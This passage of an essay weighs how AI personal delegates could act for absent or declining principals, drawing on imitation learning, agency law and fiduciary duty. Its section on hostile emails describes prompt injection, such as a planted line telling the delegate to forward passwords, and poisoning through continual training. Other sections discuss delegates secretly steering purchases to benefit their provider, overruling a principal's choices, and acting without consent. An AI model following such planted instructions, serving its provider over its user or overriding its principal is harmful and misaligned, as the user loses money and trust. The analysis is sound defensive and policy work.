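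*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) offers a theoretical model of this expectation, in which an agent risks irreparable disaster with every decision and can ask a mentor what to do. The aim is for the agent to avoid disaster nearly as well as its mentor in the long run, while the share of decisions it asks about falls toward zero. The total number of questions can still grow. If it grew with the square root of the number of decisions, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The model requires a mentor who is always available and whose way of deciding never changes.

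### What questions add to a record of daily life

Gwern thinks that recording everything a person does is useful for getting a delegate started and keeping it up to date, but that the delegate soon learns little more from the recordings. Most days are alike, and people rarely do unusual things or think hard about their preferences. If someone has approved the same invoices every month for eight years, those approvals don't show what they would do if a supplier went bankrupt owing them money.

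Suppose a principal will accept a late delivery only if the discount is at least some minimum, which is a whole-number percentage from 1 to 100. The delegate can find the minimum in at most seven questions by asking about 50%, then about 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and so on, halving the range each time. But if every supplier in the archive offered 5% and the principal always refused, the archive shows only that the minimum is above 5%, however many years it covers.

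More generally, Gwern claims that well-chosen questions can reduce error exponentially, while random samples reduce it only with the square root of their number, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. This is plausible for simple cases like the discount, but less so for a principal who would take 20% on a Monday and refuse it on a Thursday, because one misleading answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range.

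Few decisions can be settled by searching for a number, so the delegate also has to come up with its own questions. Gwern already does something similar with existing models. He gives a model an essay or interview, and it drafts many questions, writes several possible answers to each, and then chooses the most interesting question. Good questions tend to be ones whose answers the model can't predict. For his prototype, he suggests scoring a question by how much the answer changes the model's written profile of him. He often needs a break after answering one, which suggests that the questions are good and that each takes well over $2 worth of attention.

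He is optimistic that the delegate would need few questions, because he thinks people's personalities and moral values differ along fairly few dimensions and that kilobits of information might capture them. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so at five questions a day, two kilobits would take 400 days even if the delegate chose every question perfectly. More detailed answers would shorten this. But the delegate would also need facts that a description of personality and values leaves out, such as what the principal promised her sister in March.

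A principal's answers can also conflict with her records. She may sincerely tell her delegate that she would drop any client who was rude to her staff, when her email shows that she has kept three who were. Gwern wants a delegate to help people develop their ideals, so he might want it to follow her answer, while her business partner might want it to follow the email.

### A version with several clones and a limit on drift

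Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose a similar delegate with more structure around it. Their "avatar" has a model of its user in two parts. One represents how the person thinks, including their values, decision style and attitude to risk, and the other holds what they know and have experienced. Separate clones for work, errands and social life share this model. In the formal version, the developer looks for the model that best predicts the person's recorded behaviour, while limiting how inconsistent its character may be from one context to another. A further condition limits drift:

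*D*(avatar's model of the person, the person) ≤ δ

where *D* measures the distance between the two and δ is the largest distance allowed.

Wu and colleagues pay more attention to authority than Gwern does. In one of their examples, engineers find a defect that blocks a product launch. The project manager's avatar may postpone the internal launch, update the schedule and tell the teams involved. It may not waive the engineers' objection or change what the sales team has promised a customer, even if it is sure the manager would want to. At the highest of their four levels of autonomy, people only audit the avatar's work afterwards, settle disputes and revise its policies. An avatar can have different levels of autonomy in different domains, and its user can revoke the delegation at any level.

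They also want the avatar to practise in a simulation or a closed test environment, on realistic situations built from the user's own tools and past behaviour. It would learn from how the results compare with what the user wanted. Before a vacation, a delegate could rehearse the cancelled flight and show its principal what it would do, so that she could correct it before a mistake could do harm.

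Wu and colleagues suggest comparing avatars by a score, *U* − λ*P*. *U* is the value an avatar delivers after its running costs, scaled to stay below 1. *P* is the work it makes for people, as a fraction of the work of doing the task themselves, and λ sets how heavily that work counts. If λ = 0.5, an avatar with *U* = 0.60 and *P* = 0.40 scores 0.40, while one with *U* = 0.50 and *P* = 0.10 scores 0.45. That ranking is reasonable if *U* already includes everything the extra supervision achieved. But if the supervision would also prevent a rare $20,000 mistake that never came up in the test, or keep the avatar faithful for the following year, the avatar with less supervision still scores higher because *U* leaves those benefits out.

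The position paper reports no experiments, and its drift condition is the hardest part to put into practice. A developer cannot compute *D* without some independent measure of what the person is like, and the obvious way to get one is to ask them.

### How far a small error spreads

Gwern bases his hope of rapidly falling errors on imitation learning, the study of systems that learn by copying an expert. Here the expert is the principal. Suppose a delegate has learned only from her records, and errs with probability ε in the kinds of situation she meets. It now makes *T* decisions in a row, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Write *J*(π\*) for her expected total cost and *J*(π) for the delegate's. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that

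*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

and in the worst case the extra cost really does grow with the square of *T*.

The square appears because an error changes what happens next. If the delegate wrongly tells a client that the goods ship on Monday, the client's next email is one the principal would never have received, and her archive has no example of how to answer it. The delegate has *T* chances to make its first error, each with probability about ε, and in the worst case that error makes every later decision wrong too, for a total of up to *T* wrong decisions.

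With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the bound allows up to 100² × 0.01 = 100 extra wrong decisions, which is all of them. The bound is loose at these values. If the delegate has a 1% chance of erring at each step and its first error ruins everything afterwards, it will spoil about 37 decisions on average. In a published example by Kääriäinen, where a second error can cancel the first, the average is about 29. Both figures are far above the one mistake that a principal might expect from a delegate described as "99% accurate".

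*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's own behaviour. Then it acts, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached. The learner adds these answers to its training data, retrains, and acts again. After enough rounds, the data includes the learner's typical mistakes and how the expert would recover from them.

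A learner with error rate ε in the situations that it reaches *itself* satisfies a better bound:

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε

*u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When *u* = 1, the extra cost over 100 decisions is at most 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, compared with 100 before. When *u* = 5, it is at most 5. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, *u* is as large as *T* and the bound is 100 again. The value of *u* is small for a delegate that only moves meetings, but large if the delegate can also sign contracts.

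The two bounds also define ε differently, and a 1% error rate is harder to reach in the unfamiliar situations that a delegate's own actions create. DAgger comes within a constant of the better bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, but the proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a type of loss function that large neural networks don't generally have.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert. A learner that only copied the human's laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a bad position. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program, the copying learner kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped early and never showed how to get free. A principal's sent mail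 has the same defect, since it doesn't show how to recover from mistakes that only the delegate makes.

The racing result took around 15,000 steering corrections, at about 1,000 a lap. A person can produce those by holding a joystick, but nobody will annotate 15,000 emails. Gwern's selective questions are meant to require far fewer answers, but then the DAgger guarantee no longer strictly applies, because it relies on an expert's answer for every situation the learner visits.

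Recent work has applied the idea to language models. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small models to fix real software bugs. The models solved 22.9% and 23.4% of the test problems with plain copying, and 27.3% and 29.8% with DAgger-style corrections. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PivotOPD*, traced failed runs back to an early mistake and found that guiding the model for just a few turns afterwards could often rescue the task. In both studies the teacher was another AI model. Li and colleagues had theirs supply the right action at every turn, which a human principal would struggle to do.

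The case against pure copying has also weakened. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the penalty need not grow with *T*². With the logarithmic loss, the standard one for training language models, copying from records can keep the penalty proportional to *T*. This holds if the model can represent the expert's way of deciding exactly and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Corrections are then not guaranteed to improve on copying without further assumptions. If the expert varies, the quadratic penalty can return, although a condition similar to recoverability again prevents it. Real principals vary, and no archive can establish that a model has represented one of them exactly, so for a delegate, corrections from the principal are still safer to rely on.

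### Drift over a lifetime

An AI system that never stops learning may gradually come to value different things. Gwern thinks this is acceptable in a personal delegate, because the drift only has to be slow and subtle enough not to matter much within one human lifetime, and the delegate can ask when it is unsure what is good. He offers no measurements, however, and even slow drift can add up over a lifetime. Suppose each day's training changes what the delegate would do in one situation out of 10,000, chosen at random, and no change is ever reversed. After a two-week vacation, the delegate would decide 0.14% of situations differently. After eight years it would decide about 25% differently, and after thirty years about two-thirds, although no single day's change would be noticeable.

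As a safeguard, he would keep the principal's documents, answers and commands in a log that software can add to but not alter. A developer could use it to train a fresh model at any time, which would discard any drift in the old weights. But the log would also collect the delegate's own messages, which may eventually outnumber the principal's, so the developer would need to know who wrote each one. The principal may also change. Wu and colleagues expect user and avatar to evolve together, and a principal who reads her delegate's drafts every day may come to write like them. The two would then agree more often, even though the delegate had learned nothing more about her.

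Li and colleagues measured a related quantity, how far their smaller model's choices were from its teacher's in situations the smaller model reached by itself. With plain copying, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 on their scale, then widened to 0.126 as training continued. With corrections, it stayed near 0.10. So corrections can keep a learner close to its teacher, at least over one training run on coding tasks with a teacher that doesn't change. Gwern himself cites a less encouraging finding, that training a model purely to be helpful can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Such side effects would have many chances to appear in a delegate that trains every day.

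### Would a fixed identity resist hostile messages?

Email from strangers may contain instructions aimed at the delegate, such as a line telling it to forward the principal's passwords. Gwern thinks generic chatbots are vulnerable because they serve everybody. Almost any instruction would be legitimate for some user, so a chatbot has little basis for refusing. He mentions a Meta support bot that reset passwords for hackers who simply asked. He argues that a delegate that knows it acts for one particular person would, like that person, treat the line about passwords as a strange thing to find in an email. He labels this as speculation.

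The argument is most convincing for requests that would be absurd coming from that principal. It is weaker for a message from a supplier's hacked account announcing new bank details, because real suppliers send such messages too. People fall for these messages, and a delegate that decides as its principal would may also fall for them. Gwern's great-aunt protected herself by handing her calls to somebody who would not respond as she did, whereas an accurate emulation of her might have believed the callers.

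Continual training also gives attackers another way to manipulate the delegate. If incoming mail helps adjust the weights, someone who writes often enough could influence what the delegate treats as normal. Gwern could reply that his delegate would learn from the first correction, while a frozen chatbot keeps falling for the same trick. A developer could test the main claim by sending the same hostile messages to a personal model and the generic model it was built from, then counting how often each complied.

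Wu and colleagues would secure the avatar by giving it only the access it needs, verifying actions that can't be reversed, monitoring for planted instructions, and protecting its memory and passwords, rather than by relying on identity. They would add insurance for remaining losses, but acknowledge that money can't undo every kind of harm.

### When the corrections stop

A vacation suits this view well because the principal can answer the delegate's questions and correct its rehearsals in the weeks before she leaves, then go through its log when she gets back. If a negotiation is half finished, she can take it over and let the delegate learn from how she completes it. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes this kind of training for software agents, with an expert model taking over at a random point in the learner's run. This method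 lacks DAgger's full guarantee, but it produces examples of recovering from the learner's mistakes, which an archive doesn't have.

The better bound depends on a principal who can look at the situation the delegate has created and say what she would do next, and dementia takes away that ability. Someone with an early diagnosis could still spend her good years answering hard questions, which would give the delegate information about her that no archive contains. But she will keep facing new situations, such as a move to a care home, an unfamiliar carer or a grandson who asks for a loan. If the delegate keeps training on her answers, it will learn from her confusion, as a supervised delegate would. If it stops, it will have to rely on imitation in situations she never faced while she was well, and its mistakes may compound.

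The delegate can't use its track record to decide which of these to do. Gwern would judge a delegate by how often its principal endorses its actions and how much she edits its drafts, and he thinks only her judgment counts. Even his own goal would require up to about eight hours of reviewing a day, because he wants to publish up to three essays daily, written almost entirely by the model, and allows about 160 minutes to read and criticize each one.

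## Third view: hold the delegate and its provider to the duties of someone who acts for another

Gwern's delegate answers only to its principal, so once she stops checking, only its training keeps it faithful. But people have long entrusted their affairs to others they can't check. Few patients can tell whether a surgeon operated well, and few clients read everything their lawyer files. They accept the risk partly because the law requires these professionals to put them first and lets them sue any who don't. On the third view, a delegate should be allowed to make decisions its principal never sees only if some person or company owes the principal similar enforceable duties for those decisions.

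A *fiduciary* is someone under duties of this kind. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) explains that the law tends to impose these duties when one party has power over another's affairs and the two can't agree in advance on everything that party should do. Both conditions hold for a delegate. For example, writing a contract that covered every email of a two-week vacation would take longer than answering the emails. In situations the contract doesn't cover, a fiduciary must act in the principal's interest, and a court can decide afterwards whether the fiduciary did so.

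### How one person acts for another in law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. The agent has *actual authority* to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it.

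In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) show how this works when instructions are incomplete. At 3 p.m. a boss hands an assistant a document, says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant could send it for $75 or $100 but chooses a $150 courier. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority, because the boss stressed the urgency and set no price limit. The boss may regret the expense but has to cover it.

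This test handles the flooded house better than a strict reading of the delegate's task does, because a human assistant minding the inbox could reasonably believe the principal wanted a plumber. But a reasonable agent may still not choose what the principal would have chosen, which was Gwern's standard. The two standards come closer as the agent learns more, since the legal standard is what a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have done. An assistant who had read ten years of the boss's email, and knew that he always sent parcels the cheapest way, would have less excuse for choosing the $150 courier.

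A deal can also bind a principal who never authorized it. An agent has *apparent authority* when the principal's own words or conduct lead the other party to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, describes a man who emailed a railway company from an address at a firm called Recovery Express and offered to buy old railcars. He dismantled the railcars in the railway's yard, took them away, and paid with a check for about $116,000 that bounced. The railway sued Recovery Express and lost. The court held that a company email address alone doesn't show that its holder may buy railcars for the company, because otherwise a night watchman with such an address could sign the same contracts as the president.

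In an older case, Thomas Edison's record company told its agent to hire singers only if their pay depended on each recital's revenue. The agent instead promised them the usual unconditional fee. The singers had no reason to suspect the restriction, and the court held the company to the agent's promise. A private limit on an agent may therefore give the principal little protection against people who don't know about it.

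In return for this power, the agent owes the principal three main duties. Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. The agent may not, for example, take a commission from the other side or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes. Care means working with the competence and diligence normal for such work. Obedience means staying within the agent's authority and following lawful instructions.

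These rules also determine who pays. When an agent acts within their authority, the contract binds the principal, who must also cover the agent's costs. An agent who exceeds that authority may be personally liable for the contract and go unpaid, and a disloyal agent may owe punitive damages as well. The principal must still perform the contract if the agent had apparent authority.

### Software as a tool

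DeMott says software can't be an agent in law. An agent must be a person, a category that includes companies and governments but excludes computer programs, which can't hold rights or owe obligations. The law treats a program as the instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. Two American statutes on electronic transactions also treat programs this way, even though they use the term "electronic agent".

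DeMott was writing about much simpler programs, but Desai and Riedl reach the same conclusion about current ones. They point out that agency requires consent, which they say software can't give. Agency law also relies on penalties, which influence only someone who cares about being sued.

If a delegate orders 1,000 units instead of 100, the law is likely to treat the order as the principal's own mistake. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was pursuing their own ends instead of doing their job, but DeMott says that a principal can't escape liability this way when a program malfunctions. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount, the airline tried to avoid liability by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

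Desai and Riedl expect more companies to try this as software appears more independent, which is one reason they oppose giving it legal personality. They cite Chopra and White, who argued the opposite in 2011, saying that nothing would be gained by withholding legal personality from programs with a lot of executive power. But a program has no money to pay damages. If its owner insured it, the owner or insurer would pay, and the law can put a duty on them directly.

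Treating software as a tool protects outsiders, who always have somebody to sue. It protects the principal much less, because the principal bears the consequences of the delegate's mistakes and cannot sue the delegate as a disloyal agent. The provider is the obvious party to sue, but Desai and Riedl expect its terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do. They also think it is unclear how much product liability law would help.

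### How a provider could profit from disloyalty

Suppose a user tells a delegate to buy a certain phonograph for less than $450. The delegate pays $350, although another shop sells the identical model for $300. Desai and Riedl, who devised the example, suggest that training may have given the model a preference for sellers committed to ending animal cruelty, or that its provider may earn a commission from the more expensive shop. The user sees only a purchase that came in $100 under budget, and is probably pleased. Desai and Riedl argue that developers' usual aims of making models helpful, honest and harmless don't address this kind of conflict, and they want developers to add loyalty.

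Developers may even train models to put someone other than the user first. Desai and Riedl discuss the February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models, which ranked instructions from the platform and from the developer of an application above those of the user. In one example from those rules, a customer asks a store's assistant for a competitor's product, and the assistant offers the store's own instead. This is normal for a shop assistant, but a delegate that followed the same ranking would, in the legal sense, be working for the company that deployed it.

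*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), gives Amazon as a current example. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, introduced in April 2025, buys products from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a user's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon has an incentive to keep people in its app and to favour its advertisers, and according to the brief it doesn't tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others. The brief offers no evidence that Amazon has steered shoppers to serve these interests.

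The information that makes a delegate useful also makes disloyalty more harmful. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that a system with access to someone's accounts and messages can infer financial distress or cognitive decline that they never disclosed. The same data may also show how much they are willing to pay. If it shows that a principal would pay $900 for a flight, a disloyal provider could have the delegate book an $850 ticket when a $600 one was available, and she would think she had saved $50. A provider that detected a customer's cognitive decline before the family did would know that this customer was less likely than others to question a renewal.

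### Putting the duty on the company

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a legal duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. They think it would take a statute or regulation, because courts are unlikely to find such a duty in existing agency law. An agent in law acts under the principal's direct control, and users don't have that control over the companies behind their software. They model the duty on a 1974 American law on employee benefits, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. A provider would owe loyalty only for what its delegate did with a user's authority and within the scope of the task. They would begin with sectors such as healthcare and finance, which already have fiduciary duties.

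The duty would include at least four obligations:

- The provider must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the delegate's choices, such as referral fees.
- It must not steer users towards its own or its partners' products in ways that materially undermine their interests.
- It may use the data it collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
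- It must get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

Disclosure alone would not be enough, because a user can't assess a conflict without seeing the options the delegate rejected. Under the data rule, Tallinn and Ngo's plan to train the next version of a delegate on its users' corrections would need each user's consent. Genasci Smith and colleagues keep the approval rule narrow because a delegate that had to ask about everything would be pointless, but even a narrow rule would delay some decisions while the user is on vacation.

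American law is still far from imposing these duties. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and bar agents from benefiting at their users' expense. It was still a discussion draft in August. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but in May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one about transparency and automated decisions. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but the AI cases that Genasci Smith and colleagues describe were about exaggerated marketing, including one company's claims for an AI lawyer. None involved an agent that favoured its provider.

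Outsiders also need to know whom they are dealing with. A delegate now usually logs in with its principal's credentials, so a bank can't tell the two apart or see what the delegate is allowed to do. Genasci Smith and colleagues want digital identifiers that show who the user is, which company controls the delegate, and what the user has authorized. If a supplier could see that a delegate's limit was $500, it would struggle to claim it reasonably believed the delegate had authority to sign a $20,000 contract.

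If delegates identified themselves, businesses could also turn them away more easily. In March 2026 a court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose shopping agent had been using Amazon's site without revealing that it was software. The injunction rests on a computer fraud statute and is not a final judgment. Desai and Riedl think businesses should be free to refuse software they don't trust. But Amazon has its own shopping agent, and a store that can exclude independent delegates may leave its customers with only the store's agent, which has a conflict of interest.

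### Turning duties into design

Benthall and Shekman divide the design of a fiduciary AI system into six steps, which an auditor can also use to check an existing system. The steps could apply, for example, to a delegate that a daughter sets up to manage her father's household bills.

The designer first establishes the *context*, meaning the purpose of the work and the rules that already govern it. The next step is *identification*, or deciding who the principals are, here the father. Benthall and Shekman's example is a medical system that serves patients but takes commands from staff. In *assessment*, the designer determines the father's interests from his behaviour, his stated preferences, measures of his well-being, or a legal standard of what a reasonable person would want. If his wife is also a principal, the designer must also decide how to weigh their interests when they conflict,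 which is called *aggregation*. The law rules out favouritism but doesn't always require equal treatment.

The designer then has to make the system serve those interests. *Loyalty* combines this general aim with specific rules, such as confidentiality. *Care* means guarding against foreseeable errors. For example, if the training data includes few people in their eighties, the system may make assumptions that suit younger customers.

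Benthall and Shekman's procedure conflicts with Gwern's in two ways. They advise against training a system directly to copy what its principal does, because people often act against their own interests and may want a fiduciary for that reason. They would also avoid having a system continuously learn a person's interests while it works, since it could then manipulate what it learns.

They favour a delegate that serves its principal's best interests over one that simply obeys. In their mild example, an email provider keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident. But a delegate could use the same reasoning to stop its principal from spending her savings on a boat, which is the kind of overruling that Tallinn and Ngo feared. Agency law is closer to Tallinn and Ngo's position. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a human agent who thinks the boat is a mistake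 can argue or resign, but must follow lawful instructions while in the job. A delegate could similarly obey its principal where her instructions are clear and use her best interests to fill the gaps.

Benthall and Shekman don't test the procedure on a working system, and they say that following it would never be enough to guarantee compliance with the law.

### When the principal loses capacity

An agent's ordinary authority generally ends when the principal loses capacity. DeMott explains that under the old common law this happened automatically, so nobody could appoint an agent for the period when they would need one most. Every American jurisdiction now lets people who are still competent sign a document, usually called a *durable power of attorney*, that keeps the agent's authority in force after they lose capacity.

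Without such a document, the agent's authority for each kind of act ends when the principal loses the capacity for it. Under the American Law Institute's rule, this happens only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. During a gradual decline, an agent could therefore keep acting for a long time on authority the principal could no longer give. A delegate's logs might contain the earliest evidence of the decline, such as bills paid twice and appointments missed, but the rule leaves open whether evidence that no person has read would count as notice.

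The rule also assumes a human or corporate agent. If a delegate is only a tool, it has no authority to lose, and its acts count as the principal's own. The legal question is then probably whether she could have made the contract herself. Meanwhile, the software would keep running on her old settings until somebody stopped it.

A power of attorney appoints an agent, and an agent must be a person, so by DeMott's reasoning an AI system can't hold one, though it can assist the human who does. A daughter with her father's power of attorney could use a delegate to sort his mail and pay his bills. The delegate would be her instrument, and she would have to answer for its mistakes. It is less clear how many of her decisions she could leave to it. An agent needs authority to appoint a subagent, and software can't be a subagent, so it would be safer for the father to say in the document what she may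 automate. He could also say whether she should choose what he would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment.

A company is a person in law, so a provider might seek the appointment itself, if the state's rules on powers of attorney allowed it. This would make the conflict of interest much worse. An agent may profit from the principal's affairs only with the principal's informed consent, which the father could no longer give. The American Law Institute's rules allow a principal to consent to a specified type of transaction that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course, so he might have agreed to some commissions in advance. But he would have needed full disclosure first, and ticking a box when he signed up would probably not be enough.

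### Who would notice a breach

Lawsuits compensate people after the harm, and only if somebody notices it. Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for bad agents, may not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The phonograph buyer lost $50, would probably never find out, and wouldn't sue over it anyway, but a million such purchases would cost users $50 million.

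Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would miss most breaches of this kind. They want providers to report serious incidents to the FTC, including unauthorized actions and major departures from a user's instructions. Such reports could alert the regulator to the deleted inbox, but a company that deliberately steers its customers is unlikely to report itself.

Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about monitoring because developers can build reporting into software, whereas a human agent can easily ignore a duty to report. They recommend that providers keep logs in case of litigation, and that a delegate explain irreversible actions both before and after taking them. A delegate with the boss's document could tell him that it was about to spend $150 because the matter was urgent and he had set no limit. He could then set one. A model's explanation may not match how it made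 the choice, so it is easier to prove from a log that a delegate exceeded its budget than to prove why it preferred one shop.

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by testing the delegate. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 trial purchases with the provider's commissions in place and another 1,000 without them. If the shop that pays commission gets 70% of the purchases in the first set and 50% in the second, the auditor has strong evidence of steering without having to interpret the model. No single customer could run such a test, so a regulator would have to require it and give auditors access.

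Insurance could also help, because an insurer that pays for a delegate's errors has a reason to demand logs and audits before it sells a policy. But an insurer loses money only when somebody makes a claim, so it would worry more about the $20,000 contract than about the $50 overcharge. Outside records can reveal some of the errors that nobody claims for. A *Washington Post* reporter learned from his credit card company that OpenAI's Operator agent had spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs without consulting him, though he still had to read the notification and recognise the mistake.

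Someone with dementia may do neither, so another person would have to read the records for her. An auditor who has never met her can do much of that work, such as finding a hidden commission, a payment over the limit or a use of her data that she didn't allow. But the auditor couldn't tell from the log whether she would have wanted to sell her house.

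## Fourth view: leave consequential decisions to people

On the fourth view, only a person should decide whether to sell a principal's house, even if her delegate is honest, legally accountable and very good at predicting her choices. The delegate could still collect valuations and book a surveyor.

One argument for this view is about risk, and it weakens as delegates improve. Three others would apply even to a delegate that always predicted its principal correctly: somebody must be able to answer for a decision, some acts lose their value when the person doesn't perform them, and people who stop deciding lose the ability to decide.

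### Risk grows with the control people give up

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that giving an agent more control increases the risks to people. They sort agents into five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it picks tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code, so its developers no longer control what it can do.

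Mitchell and colleagues then consider how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy and accuracy. They rely on product descriptions and earlier research, and run no experiments. They conclude that risks to safety, security and privacy all increase. For example, an agent that can pay bills from a bank account can also empty it, and steps that are harmless on their own can do harm together. Some benefits also increase, such as how much the agent can help. They favour agents that leave people some control, and see no clear benefit in full autonomy.

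This definition of full autonomy is a poor guide for personal delegates. A delegate with tools only for sending email and signing documents would not count as fully autonomous, but it could sell the person's house.

Rising risk doesn't show where to stop delegating either, since the benefits rise too. The ask-or-act rule weighs the two, but it needs a reliable estimate of *p*, the chance that the delegate is right. A principal can estimate *p* for rescheduling meetings by checking hundreds of them, but most people sell too few houses to do the same for house sales. The argument for leaving decisions to people is therefore most convincing when a decision is irreversible and there is no track record for it. Better evidence about delegates' judgment would weaken the argument.

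Following this advice is only a small inconvenience for a vacationer, because few decisions of this size come up in two weeks and most of them can wait. Waiting doesn't help someone whose mind is declining. Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. A man who can no longer follow a contract isn't competent to make such a check, and leaving the decision to him could be riskier than leaving it to the delegate. In that case, the risk argument favours having another person decide only if that person would make fewer mistakes than the delegate, or mistakes that are easier to correct.

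### Someone who can explain the decision

The legal duties of the third view help determine who pays for a delegate's mistakes. But if a woman's delegate refuses her brother a loan, he may want to know why, which is a question about *answerability*. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a person is answerable for an action if it makes sense for others to ask them for the reasons that justify it. The woman can be answerable without being to blame, since she may have had excellent reasons. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) adds that whoever asks must be entitled to ask.

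Suppose the delegate correctly predicted that she would refuse the loan, and refused it while she was away. If she tells her brother "my delegate predicted I'd say no", she explains why he got the message but gives him no reason for the refusal. The delegate could supply a reason, but she never weighed it herself. A more accurate prediction wouldn't answer her brother's complaint that nobody considered his request. Software that predicts what an unconscious patient would choose faces a similar objection.

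Philosophers have discussed a more general version of this problem since 2004, when Matthias described a "responsibility gap", in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports little agreement on any solution to the moral side of the problem.

The gap is narrower for a personal delegate, because the principal chose to use it and can set its rules. If she told it never to lend relatives more than $500, she can defend that rule to her brother, but she would struggle to defend a refusal based on the delegate's own judgment of his character. Answerability therefore allows a good deal of delegation under rules the principal understands, but much less open-ended discretion where others can reasonably expect an explanation.

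Putting a person's name on the decision isn't enough. *Towards Accountability* discusses an employee who uses software to evaluate job candidates but was poorly trained, so she doesn't know the software is unsuitable for the position. She can sincerely explain why she relied on it, but a rejected candidate would have little reason to be satisfied.

A vacationer can usually explain a refusal once she gets home, when she can read the exchange and stand by the refusal or reverse it. A principal with advanced dementia may never be able to do so. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may go on operating after its owner dies, and suggests that legal personhood for the agent could help when nobody else can be held to account. That might give the brother a party to sue, but he would still have no human who could explain the refusal. It is simpler for a surrogate to make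 such decisions and explain them. Answerability is therefore a strong reason to keep a person involved as a mind declines, although that person doesn't have to be the principal.

### Condolences, thanks and apologies

In *My AI executive assistant writes in its own voice*, Rajiv describes two agents that handle his email. One sends routine notes in its own voice and refers to him in the third person, as a human assistant would. The other drafts messages in his voice, and he reviews every word. He gives the first agent more freedom partly because, when it gets a meeting wrong, he hasn't personally said anything false. In the ask-or-act rule, writing as an assistant lowers *L*, the loss from a mistake. But he never lets the first agent send thanks, condolences or congratulations, because he thinks their whole value is that they come from a person, which the agent can't provide however well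 it predicts his wording.

The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarizes six preregistered studies in which Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) tested how 3,935 British participants judge this kind of outsourcing. When someone used AI for personal messages such as love letters, apologies and wedding vows, participants saw that person as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when the person had been open about using AI and had a good reason. Participants were far less critical of people who used AI to write code or plan a schedule.

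*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) suggests that the effort of finding the words is evidence that the feeling is real. On this account, the reader of an apology labeled "AI-assisted" can't tell whether the sender is sorry or just knows that an apology is due.

But people don't always react this way. Most participants interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) took another person's use of AI as a sign of effort, and only a few found it insincere. One almost cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI system how to talk to her. But the mother had sought advice and then spoken to her daughter herself. If a delegate had noticed the strained relationship and sent a kind message on its own, the daughter would have had much less reason to be moved.

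These studies measure how people react when they know about the AI. A delegate could avoid that reaction by hiding its role, but then the recipient would value the message only because of a false belief about who wrote it. If a client's father dies while the principal is out of reach, the delegate can reply that the principal is away and hasn't seen the news yet. It can then put the news at the top of her list so that she can send her own condolences when she returns, even though they will be late.

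A woman with dementia may no longer be able to write a letter of condolence, but she can still ask for one, listen to a draft and sign it. Later, when she can't take part at all, her family can write in their own names. This argument therefore applies to both cases, but it covers few decisions, most of which involve little money. It has little bearing on selling a house, unless the seller cares about choosing the buyer herself.

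### Losing the ability to decide

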